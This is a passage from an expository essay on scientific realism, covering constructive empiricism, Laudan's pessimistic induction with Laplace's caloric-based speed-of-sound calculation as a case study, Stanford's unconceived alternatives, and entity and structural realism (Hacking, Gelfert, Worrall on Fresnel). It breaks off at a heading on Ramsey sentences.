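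He is more persuasive against an empiricist version of the inference, on which we should believe that the best explanation is empirically adequate. "It is raining" explains why the streets are wet, but "everything observable is as if it were raining" does not. So someone who infers the second claim is no longer inferring an explanation. Constructive empiricists can accept this, because van Fraassen never endorsed that version of the inference.

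### What is observable?

Constructive empiricists need a distinction between observable and unobservable things that bears on what we should believe. Van Fraassen counts a thing as observable if we would observe it without instruments when it is present to us in suitable circumstances. Jupiter's moons are observable because an astronaut could go and look at them, but electrons are not.

Grover Maxwell had attacked the distinction between observable and unobservable entities in *The Ontological Status of Theoretical Entities* (1962). He imagined a scientist called Jones who lived before the microscope and explained infections by "crobes", creatures too small to see. Jones's methods of disinfection cut the death rate by 40% in ten years. Some philosophers still insisted that crobes were only convenient fictions, but then somebody invented the microscope.

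Maxwell argued that looking through a microscope differs only in degree from ordinary seeing. We can look through a vacuum, a windowpane, spectacles, binoculars, a low-power microscope and a high-power microscope, and no step in the series separates seeing from inferring. His second series, of things we look at, runs from hydrogen molecules, through large proteins and viruses that we can "see" only with an electron microscope, to diamonds, each of which is a single molecule that we can hold. He thought it absurd to say that some things in this series exist less than others.

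Van Fraassen agrees that observability has nothing to do with existence. Flying horses would be observable, but there are none. He also accepts that "observable" is vague, as most words are, but says it is useful as long as there are clear examples of what is and isn't observable. Maxwell had also argued that almost anything could become observable, since a human mutant might be born who could see X-rays. Van Fraassen answers that "observable" means observable by us as we are, just as we do not call the Empire State Building portable just because a giant could carry it.

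These answers show that there is a distinction, but not that we should care about it. Paul Churchland pressed this point in 1985, noting that humans can change their location but not their size, and asking why that accident should give us better reason to believe in distant moons than in nearby viruses. He also imagined beings like us who are born with an electron microscope attached to the left eye. They would believe in viruses because they see them. We get the same images when we look through an electron microscope, so it seems arbitrary to deny us the same grounds for believing in viruses.

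Van Fraassen replied that it depends on whether we count these beings as members of our epistemic community, the group whose observations we treat as our own. If we do, viruses become observable. If we do not, we can treat the beings as reliable instruments, like any person using an electron microscope. This is consistent, but it is strange for a belief about viruses to depend on whom we admit to the group.

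Van Fraassen drew the line at human senses because he held that experience is our only legitimate source of information about the world, a statement he questioned in 2002. In a 2001 essay, he applied the distinction to light, which he counts as unobservable, and suggested that one could be agnostic about whether it exists. He also compared the image in a microscope to a rainbow, which people can photograph although there is no coloured arch in the sky. We can check a tree's reflection in a pond by looking at the tree, but we cannot check a microscope image this way because we cannot look at the specimen separately. Ian Hacking argued that agreement between different kinds of microscope provides an equivalent check.

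In 2024, Finnur Dellsén objected that scientists would surely welcome sharper senses, but if they aim only at theories that fit what present humans can observe, sharper senses would not help them and might reveal phenomena that refute a successful theory. Van Fraassen replied that science may have other aims too, such as theories of wider scope. Mohler and Monton (2025) note in *Notes to Constructive Empiricism* that he still insists truth about unobservable things is not among these aims.

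Musgrave argued in 1985 that constructive empiricists cannot even state where the line between observable and unobservable things falls. They rely on science to find out what humans can observe. Suppose that physics implies that humans cannot observe electrons. A constructive empiricist believes only the claims of physics about observable things, and this claim is about electrons. So it seems that she cannot believe it, and does not know whether to be agnostic about electrons.

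Van Fraassen answered with an argument about models. If physics implies that electrons are unobservable, then none of its models has electrons in its observable part. If electrons were real and observable, something observable would fit into none of the models, and physics would not be empirically adequate. So anyone who believes that physics is empirically adequate must believe that electrons are unobservable if they exist. This argument lets van Fraassen draw the line between observable and unobservable things, but it does not answer Churchland's question about why the line matters.

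### Fine's natural ontological attitude

Arthur Fine, who had accused realists of arguing in a circle, proposed in the 1980s that both sides drop the debate. He thought they shared a core position, accepting the results of science as true in the same way as everyday truths. If chemists find that there are molecules, there are molecules, just as there are chairs.

Realists add that such claims correspond to the world, which Fine compared to thumping the desk and shouting "Really!" Some anti-realists add a special theory of truth, and others add a rule against believing in unobservable things. Fine recommended the core position with no additions and called it the natural ontological attitude. Rouse, in *Arguing for the Natural Ontological Attitude*, stresses that Fine was offering an attitude to science rather than another position between realism and anti-realism, and that this attitude would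 remove the need to interpret science philosophically.

Others doubted that Fine's attitude could stay neutral. Devitt wondered how it differed from his own realism, while van Fraassen thought it would be compatible with constructive empiricism after minor changes. Devitt seems closer to the truth. Fine believes in molecules because chemists have good evidence for them, whereas van Fraassen's agnostic withholds belief. Devitt believes in them too, and his realism includes no theory of truth. Fine rejects the further claim that the truth of theories explains the success of science, so his attitude conflicts with the miracle argument much more than with belief in molecules.

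### What is at stake in practice

A realist, a constructive empiricist and a follower of Fine could work in the same laboratory for years without disagreeing about an experiment, because they expect the same readings from the same theories. A constructive empiricist who accepts the germ theory of disease also washes her hands as often as anyone else.

Believing a theory and merely accepting it may differ when scientists combine theories. If two theories are true, everything that follows from them together is true, but theories that are only empirically adequate can have false consequences when combined. T(0) and T(v) fit the motions of the planets equally well, but give different predictions when we add the theory of a resting ether. Putnam used this point against anti-realists, since scientists combine theories all the time. Geologists who date a rock, for example, rely on nuclear physics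 and on the chemistry of minerals. Van Fraassen replied that scientists usually correct theories when they combine them, and test the result. That describes some cases well, but a realist can also explain why scientists often trust a combination before they have tested it. A constructive empiricist has to rely on the past success of such combinations.

Realists and constructive empiricists also differ about what to do when two theories fit every observable fact. A realist thinks there is still something to find out, and may count it as evidence for one theory that it explains more. A constructive empiricist agrees that at most one of the theories is true, but can use whichever is more convenient and leave open which one, if either, is true.

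## Successful theories whose entities were given up, from 1981

Van Fraassen would be agnostic about electrons even if scientists had never abandoned a successful theory. But they have abandoned many, and some anti-realists think this is the best reason to doubt current theories. Putnam argued in 1976 that if each generation of scientists decides that the theoretical entities of earlier generations do not exist, it eventually becomes hard to avoid concluding that today's entities do not exist either. Philosophers call this the pessimistic induction. Putnam saw it as a form of the old sceptical question of how we know we are not mistaken now, but one that he thought many people took seriously.

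Putnam's principle of benefit of the doubt does not cover phlogiston or the ether, so it blocks the argument from abandoned theories against realism only if such cases are unusual.

### Laudan's list

Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, argued that they are common. He listed twelve theories that were successful in their day but whose central terms, as far as we can now tell, referred to nothing:

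| Subject | What the theory relied on |
|---|---|
| Ancient and medieval astronomy | Crystalline spheres |
| Medicine | Bodily humours |
| Static electricity | Effluvia given off by charged bodies |
| Geology | A worldwide flood |
| Chemistry | Phlogiston |
| Heat | Caloric, a fluid |
| Heat | Vibrations |
| Physiology | Vital forces |
| Electromagnetism | An electromagnetic ether |
| Optics | An ether that carries light |
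| Mechanics | Circular inertia |
| Origin of organisms | Spontaneous generation |

Laudan guessed, without counting, that for every successful past theory whose terms we now think referred to something real, there were half a dozen whose terms did not.

Laudan called a theory successful if it explained a wide range of things and made correct predictions. He argued that realists could not insist on a much stricter standard, because they want to explain why science in general succeeds, and by a very strict standard much of it has not. Some of his examples would meet a strict standard anyway. Augustin Fresnel's ether theory of light, for instance, implied that the shadow of a round disc should have a bright spot at its centre, and experiments confirmed this surprising prediction.

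Laudan also argued that a theory can refer to real things and still fail. In the eighteenth century, atomic theories of chemistry did so badly that most chemists abandoned them. William Prout's theory that heavier atoms are made of hydrogen seemed to be refuted repeatedly in the nineteenth century, partly because chlorine atoms weigh about 35.5 times as much as hydrogen atoms. Alfred Wegener's theory of moving continents was unsuccessful for about thirty years. Most of a theory's claims about real things can be false, so reference alone does not explain success.

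Realists can reply that the miracle argument relies on approximate truth as well as reference. Laudan answered that nobody had defined approximate truth well enough to show that it leads to success. One proposal, in the spirit of the philosopher Karl Popper, is that a theory is approximately true if far more of its consequences are true than false. Suppose a theory has 1,000 consequences, 900 of them true, and scientists have tested 50. All 50 could be among the 100 false ones. This is a fair objection to the proposal, but realists may not need a general definition. Newton's formula for momentum is approximately true at low speeds in a sense that anyone can check by calculation.

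Another reply is that only some of a successful theory's terms have to refer. Laudan pointed out that this weakens the case for convergence. Putnam and Boyd wanted scientists to look for new theories that preserve the referents of old ones. If any given term in a successful theory might refer to nothing, scientists have no reason to preserve its supposed referent.

He also denied that scientists generally follow this strategy. To his knowledge, nobody criticised the wave theory of light for dropping the particles of the earlier theory. A new theory also cannot contain all of an old one as a limiting case if it rules out the old theory's entities. Ether physicists made claims about the ether's density, for example, but special relativity has no ether. Some equations of the old physics survive as limiting cases, but a realist who believed in the ether believed more than those equations.

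### What the history could establish

Laudan's examples can support two different arguments. One is the pessimistic induction: most successful past theories were false, so most successful present theories probably are too. This argument is good only if the examples are a fair sample of past theories and present theories resemble past ones in the ways that matter.

The induction also seems to undermine itself. We think the caloric theory is false because present physics contradicts it, so if we conclude that present physics is false, we lose that reason. Stanford (2003), in *Pyrrhic Victories for Scientific Realism*, shows how to avoid this problem. Successive theories of the same subject contradict one another, so at most one of them can be true. If all of them were successful, then successful theories are often false.

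The other argument uses counterexamples to refute the rule that if a theory is successful, its central terms refer and it is approximately true. One clear exception is enough, and the critic need not assume that present science resembles past science. But most realists say only that success makes truth probable, and to refute that, a critic has to show that exceptions are frequent. Even a single exception is awkward for realists, though, because the theory's truth can't explain its success. If physicists made good predictions with caloric although there is no caloric, realists need another explanation for those predictions' success.

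Frequent exceptions would also undermine Nyström's defence of the miracle argument, which works only if false theories rarely succeed.

Laudan concluded only that realists had not yet made their case. He wrote that he had not ruled out realism in principle.

Some realists respond by shortening the list of past theories on which the induction relies, as Psillos tries to do in *Resisting the pessimistic induction*. If a theory must belong to a mature science and make novel predictions to count, humours and crystalline spheres are excluded. Laudan objected that realists often define a mature science as one in which new theories contain old ones as limiting cases, which makes convergence true by definition. In any case, nineteenth-century physics was mature by most standards, so the ether and caloric remain on the list.

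### The speed of sound

Caloric was supposed to be a fluid that heats things when it accumulates in them. One of the successes that philosophers most often credit to the caloric theory is Pierre-Simon Laplace's calculation of the speed of sound.

Sound travels through air as a series of compressions, and it travels faster if the air springs back more strongly. Isaac Newton assumed that air stays at the same temperature when a sound wave compresses it. Its pressure is then proportional to its density, and the speed of sound is

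v = √(p/ρ)

where p is the pressure of the air and ρ is its density. At 0 °C and normal atmospheric pressure, this gives about 280 metres per second. The measured speed is about 331.

*Laplace and the Speed of Sound* (Finn 1964) describes how Newton dealt with the discrepancy. His theoretical value was 979 feet per second, while the best experiments gave 1,142. Newton proposed that particles of air take up a tenth of the distance sound travels and that sound crosses them instantly, which raised his value to 1,088. He attributed the remaining gap to water vapour. This fitted the measurement, but he had no independent evidence for either adjustment, and later physicists rejected his explanation.

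Laplace realised by 1802 that compressing air warms it. A sound wave compresses air so quickly that the heat has no time to escape. Suppose that a wave compresses air at 0 °C by 1%. At a constant temperature, its pressure would rise by 1%. But the air also warms by about 1.1 °C, which is 0.4% of its absolute temperature of 273 kelvin, and this raises the pressure by another 0.4%. The total rise is 1.4%, so air resists the compression 1.4 times as strongly as Newton assumed. The corrected formula is

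v = √(γp/ρ)

where γ, about 1.4 for air, is the ratio of two specific heats. One is the heat needed to warm a quantity of air by one degree while it expands at constant pressure. The other is the heat needed to warm it by one degree in a closed container. The square root of 1.4 is about 1.18, and 280 × 1.18 is about 331.

Caloric does not appear in the formula, but Laplace used it to explain the formula. In his 1816 lecture *On the Speed of Sound in Air and Water*, he said that when air warms and expands, only some of the caloric it absorbs raises its temperature. The rest becomes latent, or undetectable by a thermometer. He said that compressing the air releases this latent caloric and makes the air hotter. Physicists now say that compressing the air does work on it, which makes its molecules move faster.

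Laplace also relied on caloric to find a value for γ. Nobody had yet published a direct measurement of γ, but two French chemists had found that air at 36% higher pressure gave off 24% more heat as it cooled. Laplace combined these figures with assumptions about the caloric in a gas and obtained a ratio of 36/24, or 1.5. At 6 °C Newton's formula gives a speed of sound of 282.4 metres per second, and multiplying by the square root of 1.5 gives about 346, compared with the 337.2 that members of the French Academy had measured.

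The agreement was partly luck. Finn notes that the chemists should have found 36% more heat, not 24%. Laplace's method would then have given a ratio of 36/36, or 1, and so no correction.

In 1823 Laplace published a better calculation. By then Joseph Louis Gay-Lussac and a colleague had directly measured the effect of a sudden compression and obtained a ratio of 1.3748. Laplace calculated a speed of 337.7 metres per second, including a small correction for water vapour, and the latest measurement was 340.9. Finn describes this calculation as essentially independent of any theory of heat. Laplace had changed his mind several times about how caloric behaves but kept his explanation of the speed of sound. By the middle of the century, physicists were presenting that explanation without caloric.

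### Believing only the parts that worked

Usually only some of a theory's claims contribute to a given success. Philip Kitcher (in 1993) and Stathis Psillos argued from cases like this that we should believe only those claims. If the claims that produced past successes have survived, the history of science supports this more selective realism.

The 1823 calculation fits this proposal well. It requires that sudden compression warms air by a certain amount and that the heat does not escape, and physicists still accept both claims. In *A Philosophical Study Of The Transition From The Caloric Theory Of Heat* (1994), Psillos argued that the laws of heat measurement and of sudden compression did not depend on heat being a material substance. Laplace and Antoine Lavoisier had already pointed out in the 1780s that their measurements of specific heat did not depend on what heat is.

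Chang (2002), in *Preservative Realism and Its Discontents*, disagrees. He argues that beliefs about material caloric were central to the theory's successes, so caloric remains a good example for Laudan. Whewell, a nineteenth-century historian of science, had already judged that Laplace's theory of gases depended entirely on heat being material.

Both sides are partly right, because caloric's role depends on which calculation we consider. Laplace needed assumptions about caloric to obtain his value in 1816, but not in 1823. The later result is the successful one that survived, so this case favours Psillos. Other successes of the caloric theory may be harder to separate from caloric.

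The main objection to selective realism is that we can pick out the right claims only with hindsight. We know that caloric was dispensable because physicists later dispensed with it. Stanford argues that scientists at the time often judged this wrongly. Lavoisier had said that measurements of specific heat did not depend on the nature of heat, but he also wrote that it was difficult to conceive of thermal phenomena without a real, material substance that pushes molecules apart. James Clerk Maxwell was just as sure that light and other electromagnetic waves need a material medium. If leading scientists could not tell which parts of their theories were essential, we have little reason to trust our judgement about which parts of our theories will survive.

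Chang adds that we cannot infer that a claim is true just because it has survived. Scientists may keep a claim because it is convenient, or because nobody has found a way to test it.

Realists have also tried to show that abandoned terms sometimes referred to real things. Kitcher argued that the chemist Joseph Priestley's phrase "dephlogisticated air" sometimes referred to oxygen, as when he meant the gas he had found easy to breathe. At other times it referred to nothing, because he meant air without the substance that burning things supposedly give off. Stanford accepts this but thinks it does not help realists, because Priestley referred to oxygen only when his reference did not depend on his theory, and realists want us to believe what present theories say.

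Myrvold (2019), in *It would be possible to do a lengthy dialectical number on this*, warns against relying on vocabulary at all. Scientists may drop a word while keeping much of the theory, or keep a word after changing the theory radically. Physicists stopped using "caloric" but kept "atom", and we can infer little from this about how much of each theory was right.

Realists could answer the charge of hindsight with a test that scientists can apply in advance. Vickers (2013), in *A Confrontation of Convergent Realism*, considers a recipe for identifying at least some of the parts of a theory that its successful predictions don't need. Roughly, scientists take the derivation of a successful prediction and replace each assumption with the weakest one that still gives the result. Laplace could have replaced "compression releases latent caloric" with "compression warms air" in 1823, long before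 anyone knew that scientists would abandon caloric.

However, it is not obvious where this weakening should stop. "Sudden compression warms air" is a claim about observable things, so van Fraassen could believe it too. If a realist defends every past success by removing what the theory said about unobservable things, she has given up her own position. Her best cases are therefore those where a claim about unobservable things is hard to remove. Perrin's measurements of Avogadro's number are a better example than Laplace's speed of sound, because their agreement is hard to explain without molecules.

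Vickers has also studied cases that seem worse for realists. In 1916 the physicist Arnold Sommerfeld calculated small splittings in the energy levels of hydrogen by assuming that the electron moves in elliptical orbits and correcting for relativity. In 1928 Walter Gordon and Charles Galton Darwin derived exactly the same formula from Paul Dirac's new theory, in which electrons have no such orbits but do have spin, a property Sommerfeld knew nothing about. Requiring novel predictions and mathematical precision excludes the theory of humours but not Sommerfeld's theory. Vickers argued in 2020 that the old and new derivations share enough structure for a realist to explain the match. Even so, a physicist in 1920 would probably have chosen the orbits as the part of the theory to believe.

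### Theories nobody had thought of

Stanford developed a different historical argument in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006). He found that scientists often choose theories by elimination. They consider the explanations they can think of, reject all but one, and believe the one that remains. Van Fraassen's bad-lot argument says that the true explanation might not be among those they considered. Stanford argued that in the past it usually was not, since scientists repeatedly failed to think of alternatives that the evidence supported just as well and that later scientists accepted.

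One of his examples is the biologist August Weismann, who argued in 1892 that the hereditary material must differ between kinds of cell. Liver cells and skin cells have different properties, so he concluded that each cell division must share out the material unequally, until each cell has only the part it needs. He called this conclusion "inevitable". Biologists now think that nearly all the cells in a body carry the same genes but use different ones. This explanation fits Weismann's evidence equally well, but he had not considered it.

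This argument concerns scientists' ability to think of alternatives, so it doesn't require counting how many past theories were false. Stanford also divides beliefs differently from van Fraassen. He points out that we rely on theory to describe many observable things, such as supernovae, so some beliefs about these are open to doubt too. A belief about something unobservable may be safe if scientists did not reach it by elimination, or if they had good reason to think they had considered every serious possibility.

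Sherrilyn Roush argued in 2005 that Perrin's work is a case of this kind. His experiments tested a modest claim, roughly that matter contains separate, randomly moving particles too small to see, and the only alternative is its denial. Stanford replied in 2009 that this strategy does not overcome his problem, because scientists may also fail to think of ways the claim could be false that would produce the same evidence. That is possible, but an unconceived alternative to Perrin's molecules would have to explain why so many unrelated methods gave similar numbers, whereas an alternative to Weismann's theory only had to explain why cells differ.

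Realists also reply that many more people now look for alternative theories, and that they have better instruments and more mathematics than earlier scientists had. Stanford answers that peer review and competition for grants may discourage them from proposing radical ones. Both effects are plausible, and neither side has shown which is larger.

### Counting theories

In 2001 Peter Lewis (not the David Lewis who answered Putnam) argued that the pessimistic induction is a fallacy, for much the same reason that Howson gave against the miracle argument. A list of successful but false theories does not show that success is a poor sign of truth. To show that, a critic would also have to count the false theories that failed. Suppose scientists have proposed 10 true theories, all of which succeeded, and 1,200 false ones, of which 5%, or 60, succeeded. There are then six successful false theories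 for every successful true one, which is the ratio Laudan guessed, even though 95% of the false theories failed.

This is a good answer to the claim that Laudan's examples refute the link between success and truth, but it is less effective against the induction. In the example, a successful theory has only one chance in seven of being true. If scientists propose true theories no more often today, our successful theories have the same chance. A realist has to argue that the proportion of proposed theories that are true has risen, perhaps because scientists now build on background theories that are closer to the truth.

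In 2002 Marc Lange identified another mistake, which is to overlook that a few fields with a high turnover of theories can fill most of a list like Laudan's. Suppose that nine fields of science found a true theory at the first attempt and have kept it, while a tenth has discarded 27 false theories and now holds its 28th. Those 27 are 73% of the 37 theories that scientists have held, but at least nine of the ten present theories are true.

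Moti Mizrahi objected in 2013 that Laudan's examples are also a poor sample, because Laudan did not choose them at random. When Mizrahi drew a random sample of theories from reference works, he found that scientists still accepted most of them. But reference works are more likely to include theories that scientists still use, so this sample is probably biased the other way. It is also hard to decide what counts as one theory. The ether theory of light could count as one failure or as dozens, one for each model of the ether.

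Ludwig Fahrbach argued in 2011 that we should weight the history of science by how much science people have done. The number of scientific publications has grown exponentially, doubling roughly every fifteen to twenty years. If the doubling time is twenty years, the share of all work done in the last sixty years is

1 − (1/2)³ = 7/8

Most of the theories Laudan listed had been abandoned by the early twentieth century, so they belong to a small early fraction of science. Fahrbach claimed that our best theories have been stable since then, despite a vast increase in the number of tests.

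K. Brad Wray replied to Fahrbach in 2013 that scientists in earlier periods could have made the same argument. If scientific work grows at a steady exponential rate, seven-eighths of it at any date was done in the previous sixty years. A physicist in 1890 could have said that most scientific work was recent and that physicists had believed in an ether throughout that recent period. Fahrbach's argument therefore needs more than a percentage, and its stronger part is the absolute amount of evidence, since scientists have tested the existence of atoms in far more ways than anyone had tested the ether by 1890. But much new work uses a theory without testing it, so the evidence has grown less than the number of papers.

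### Claims that will last

In *Identifying Future-Proof Science* (2022), Vickers stopped looking within theories for a sign that they are true and looked instead at whether scientists agree about them. He proposed that a claim will last if at least 95% of the relevant scientists would call it an established fact, and if their community is large, international and diverse. He reasoned that such a community will have examined the evidence from many directions and that its members disagree readily, so near-unanimity is very hard to reach without overwhelming evidence.

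Vickers argues that geologists' long rejection of continental drift is only an apparent counterexample, because the opposition was never strong enough worldwide to meet the criterion. He also treats fundamental physics as a special case, because evidence there is more likely to fit several quite different theories. This exception makes the criterion more cautious but excludes a field from which realists have taken many of their favourite examples.

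Applying the criterion requires finding out what scientists think. In 2023 Vickers and a group of philosophers and social scientists emailed about 20,000 scientists in twelve countries, asking whether science had put it beyond reasonable doubt that a virus causes COVID-19. About 6,800 replied. The group wanted to show that such surveys are practical. The response suggests they are, although the scientists who reply may not be typical.

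Vickers's criterion can be applied before anyone knows how a claim will fare, unlike the judgement that caloric played no part in its theory's success. Its weakness is that it has not been tested for long, because scientific communities as large and international as it requires are mostly a product of the twentieth century. The ether, by comparison, lasted for about a hundred years after Fresnel. The criterion also covers only individual claims, such as that the continents move, and not whole theories of what moves them.

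## Believing in part of a theory, from 1983

Vickers looks for lasting claims by asking how many scientists accept them, whereas older proposals choose claims by subject matter. Entity realists believe in the things that experimenters can use, but not in the theories about those things. Structural realists believe a theory's equations, but not its account of what the equations describe. Supporters of both views hope to give up only the parts of science that the pessimistic induction threatens. Daniel Dennett's account of patterns instead changes what something must be like to exist.

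### Electrons as tools

Hacking wrote in *Representing and Intervening* (1983) that he became a realist when a friend at Stanford told him about a search for quarks, particles with a third or two thirds of an electron's charge. The experimenters suspended a small niobium ball in a magnetic field and changed its charge in steps of one electron charge. An ordinary ball's charge would pass through zero, but the charge of a ball with a loose quark on it would skip zero, for example by going from −2/3 to +1/3. The experimenters sprayed the ball with positrons to raise its charge or electrons to lower it. Hacking concluded that "if you can spray them then they are real".

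In this experiment, the Stanford group used electrons as equipment to test the hypothesis that there are quarks. The group reported fractional charges that other physicists could not confirm, but nobody took this as a reason to doubt that there are electrons.

Hacking's most detailed example was a 1978 experiment at the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center. Physicists wanted to know whether the weak force between electrons and atomic nuclei distinguishes left from right. An electron is right-handed if its spin points along its direction of motion and left-handed if it points the opposite way. The experiment worked as follows:

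1. A laser shone circularly polarised light on a crystal of gallium arsenide. Light of the right wavelength excites electrons of one spin up to three times as often as electrons of the other.
2. A coating of caesium on the crystal helped these electrons to escape, and the accelerator fired them at a target of liquid deuterium.
3. Reversing the polarisation of the light reversed the spin of most of the electrons. The physicists did this at random from one pulse to the next, so that a slow drift in the beam could not look like an effect of spin.
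4. Detectors recorded how many electrons the target scattered for each direction of spin.

Left-handed electrons scattered more often, by about one part in ten thousand, so the weak force does distinguish left from right. The physicists had relied on the charge and spin of electrons to build a device for investigating something else, the weak force. In *Experimentation and scientific realism* (2012), the online edition of the chapter that discusses the experiment, Hacking calls entities used this way "tools, instruments not for thinking but for doing".

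Hacking did not want his argument to be another inference to the best explanation. *Manipulative success and the unreal* (Gelfert, 2003) quotes his remark that we no longer have to infer the existence of electrons from explanatory success, or "what makes our minds feel good". *Reference, Success and Entity Realism* (Sankey, 2012) describes entity realism as a retreat from the truth of theories to the reality of the things they concern.

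An experimenter still has to believe some things about electrons, for example that they have negative charge and that magnets deflect them. Hacking called these low-level beliefs "home truths". Two physicists who disagree about the correct theory of the electron can share these beliefs and use the same beam. This seems to explain why scientists kept believing in electrons while J. J. Thomson's, Bohr's and Dirac's theories replaced one another.

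### Checking a microscope

Hacking also asked whether we see through a microscope. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics*, he was really asking how people come to believe a result they obtained with complicated apparatus.

One of Hacking's answers concerned the metal grids on which biologists mount specimens. A technician draws a large grid in ink, puts a letter in each square, shrinks the drawing photographically and deposits metal in the shape of the lines. The squares are then too small to see with the naked eye, but a microscope shows each one with the correct letter. Hacking argued that we can trust the image because we made the grid to have that pattern. If the shrinking had failed, it would be extraordinary for several kinds of microscope to show a perfect grid.

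Biologists can use the letters to find the same spot with different instruments. Electron microscopes show small dark dots in blood platelets. A biologist can note which lettered square contains them, look at that square with a fluorescence microscope, and find dots in the same arrangement. One instrument uses electrons and the other uses light, so they are unlikely to produce the same false image.

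A constructive empiricist can reply that "we made the grid to be that way" is itself a claim about something unobservable. This is correct for the smallest grids, though the technician can shrink the drawing in stages and check the early stages by eye. The argument about the dots is a good one, and it has the same form as Perrin's argument for molecules. But it infers that the dots are real because the agreement would otherwise be a coincidence, so here Hacking does rely on explanation.

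### Causes without laws

In *How the Laws of Physics Lie* (also 1983), Nancy Cartwright accepted some inferences from explanation and rejected others. When the leaves of her lemon tree turned yellow, she suspected that water had collected at the bottom of its barrel. She drilled a hole and foul water ran out. Water could not have caused the yellow leaves unless it was there, so anyone who accepts this explanation must believe in the water. Cartwright thought physicists infer electrons in the same way, as the causes of tracks and currents.

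Cartwright thought that fundamental laws, by contrast, may organise many facts without being true of any actual situation. Newton's law of gravitation gives the force between two bodies from their masses and their distance apart. But two electrons do not move as that law alone would suggest, because they repel each other electrically with a force about 4 × 10⁴² times as strong as their gravitational attraction. Most realists answer that the law correctly describes one part of the total force. Cartwright doubted that these parts are real and thought that only the total force is.

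Her strongest evidence was that physicists often use several incompatible mathematical models of the same laser, each for a different purpose, while agreeing about what causes the light. But she still needed a way to tell a real cause from an imaginary one. She could drill into the barrel, but Laplace, who thought that released caloric warmed the compressed air, could not look inside the air for it.

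### How do experimenters know what they are using?

Some critics think Hacking's criterion excludes too much. Dudley Shapere objected that astronomers have good evidence for things they cannot use to change anything. One example is a gravitational lens, a massive object such as a galaxy that bends the light from something behind it. Hacking accepted that his criterion gave him no reason to believe in gravitational lenses and said he was reluctant to call them observed. A defender can follow Robert Nola's proposal and treat manipulation as sufficient but not necessary for belief. The defender can then believe in gravitational lenses, but needs another reason to do so, which Hacking has not provided.

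Another objection is that experimenters need a theory to know what they are manipulating. David Resnik argued in 1994 that nobody can reasonably claim to be using a theoretical entity as a tool without evidence that the entity explains some phenomenon. Richard Reiner and Robert Pierson added in 1995 that even experimenters who know they are affecting something need a further inference to conclude that it is one kind of thing, "rather than two kinds or a thousand kinds".

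An experiment by Joseph Priestley shows how serious this is. In the early 1780s he heated the calx of lead (lead oxide) in a gas then called inflammable air. The gas disappeared and metallic lead formed. According to the phlogiston theory, a metal is a calx combined with phlogiston, so Priestley concluded that inflammable air was phlogiston and that he had put it back into the lead. He could collect this gas, measure it and use it to produce metals. We now say that the gas was hydrogen, which removed oxygen from the lead oxide. Hacking can rightly say that Priestley was manipulating something real, but the gas's usefulness as a tool didn't show that it was phlogiston.

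Manipulating a thing is better evidence that it exists when experimenters use it in many unrelated ways, because a mistaken account of it is more likely to fail somewhere. Electrons have passed far more tests of this kind than Priestley's phlogiston did. However, this reply appeals to how well an account of electrons explains the results of those tests.

### Holes in a semiconductor

Gelfert objects from the opposite direction that Hacking's criterion would make us believe in too much. His main example is the hole, a place in a semiconductor where an electron is missing.

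Imagine a row of ten seats with nine people and an empty seat at the left end. If each person in turn moves one seat to the left, the empty seat travels to the right end. In a semiconductor, electrons fill a range of energy levels called the valence band. When it is full, their velocities add up to zero and the band carries no current. If an electron with velocity v is missing, the remaining velocities add up to −v. Each electron has charge −e, so the total contribution to the current is

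(−e) × (−v) = +ev

A single positive charge moving at velocity v would make the same contribution, so a physicist can follow one imaginary positive particle instead of some 10²³ electrons.

Holes are also useful. While John Bardeen and Walter Brattain were developing the transistor in 1947, they expected to inject electrons into a semiconductor through a metal contact. One of the contacts was accidentally in the wrong place, and the device then amplified a current, but only when they reversed the planned voltage. It behaved as if they were injecting positive particles because they were injecting holes, which they used to control a current. Hacking's own example also involves holes, because exciting an electron out of the valence band of gallium arsenide leaves a hole behind.

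Physicists call holes and similar phenomena quasi-particles. Hacking had said that experimenters' ability to put a spin on electrons and use it finally establishes that electrons have spin. Gelfert points out that physicists did much the same with quasi-particles in 1999, when they injected quasi-particles of a chosen spin across the barrier between two thin films.

Gelfert argues that this leads entity realists into a contradiction. One of their home truths is that only electrons move freely through a semiconductor, but by their criterion holes are real too. Accepting holes would violate that home truth. If they reject holes instead, they need the kind of theory they wanted to do without to explain why so many electrons together behave like one positive particle.

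They could accept that quasi-particles exist. Gelfert replies that no particular set of electrons makes up a quasi-particle. If each one consists of all the electrons in the sample, many different quasi-particles consist of the same electrons. But a wave can cross a lake without any particular water crossing with it, and two waves can pass through the same water. David Wallace argued in 2003 that quasi-particles are real even though they are only patterns in a material, because physicists can create, scatter and detect them, and have no better evidence than this for other particles.

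Wallace's answer is better than denying that holes exist, but it gives up much of what Hacking wanted. Spraying something shows that it affects other things, but physicists need a theory to tell whether it is a basic ingredient of the world or a pattern in the behaviour of other things.

### Fresnel's equations

Structural realists believe that successful theories are right about structure, meaning the relations that their equations describe. Entity realists distrust this part of a theory. John Worrall, who took both the miracle argument and the pessimistic induction seriously, introduced structural realism into the recent debate in 1989. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* (2007) traces the view back to the mathematician Henri Poincaré.

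His example was Fresnel's theory of light. When light hits glass, some of it reflects and the rest bends as it enters. For light that vibrates in the plane containing the incoming and reflected rays, one of Fresnel's equations is

R/I = tan(i − r) / tan(i + r)

Here I and R are the amplitudes of the incoming and reflected light, i is the angle between the incoming ray and a line perpendicular to the surface, and r is the corresponding angle inside the glass. When light hits ordinary glass at i = 45°, it bends to r = 28.1°, so R/I is about 0.09. Brightness depends on the square of the amplitude, so the glass reflects a little under 1% of this light. At i = 56.3°, r is 33.7°. The two angles add up to 90°, and the tangent grows without limit as its angle approaches 90°, so R falls to zero. Photographers use this effect when they remove reflections from a shop window with a polarising filter.

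Fresnel thought that I and R measured how far particles of the ether move from side to side. In Maxwell's theory they measure the strength of an oscillating electric field, and physicists later concluded that there is no ether. But the equation is the same in both theories. Worrall concluded that Fresnel was wrong about what light is but right about how it behaves, and that the continuity was "one of form or structure, not of content".

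The example is unusually favourable because the whole equation survived unchanged. More often, the old equation is only a limiting case of the new one, as with Newton's and Einstein's formulas for momentum. A structural realist can count this as approximate agreement, but has to decide how close the agreement must be.

Critics have offered other explanations of what survived. Stemeroff (2022) reports Psillos's worry that scientists might keep old equations only for pragmatic reasons. Reusing an equation that gives correct results saves effort, whether or not it reveals anything about an unobservable world. Saatsi (2005) argues that Fresnel succeeded because he was right about certain properties that very different things can share. For instance, Fresnel assumed that the part of the vibration parallel to the glass must match on both sides of the surface, and the electric field also meets this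 condition. If Saatsi is right, Fresnel's theory was right about more than its equations, although it was wrong about the ether.

### Ramsey sentences and Newman's objection

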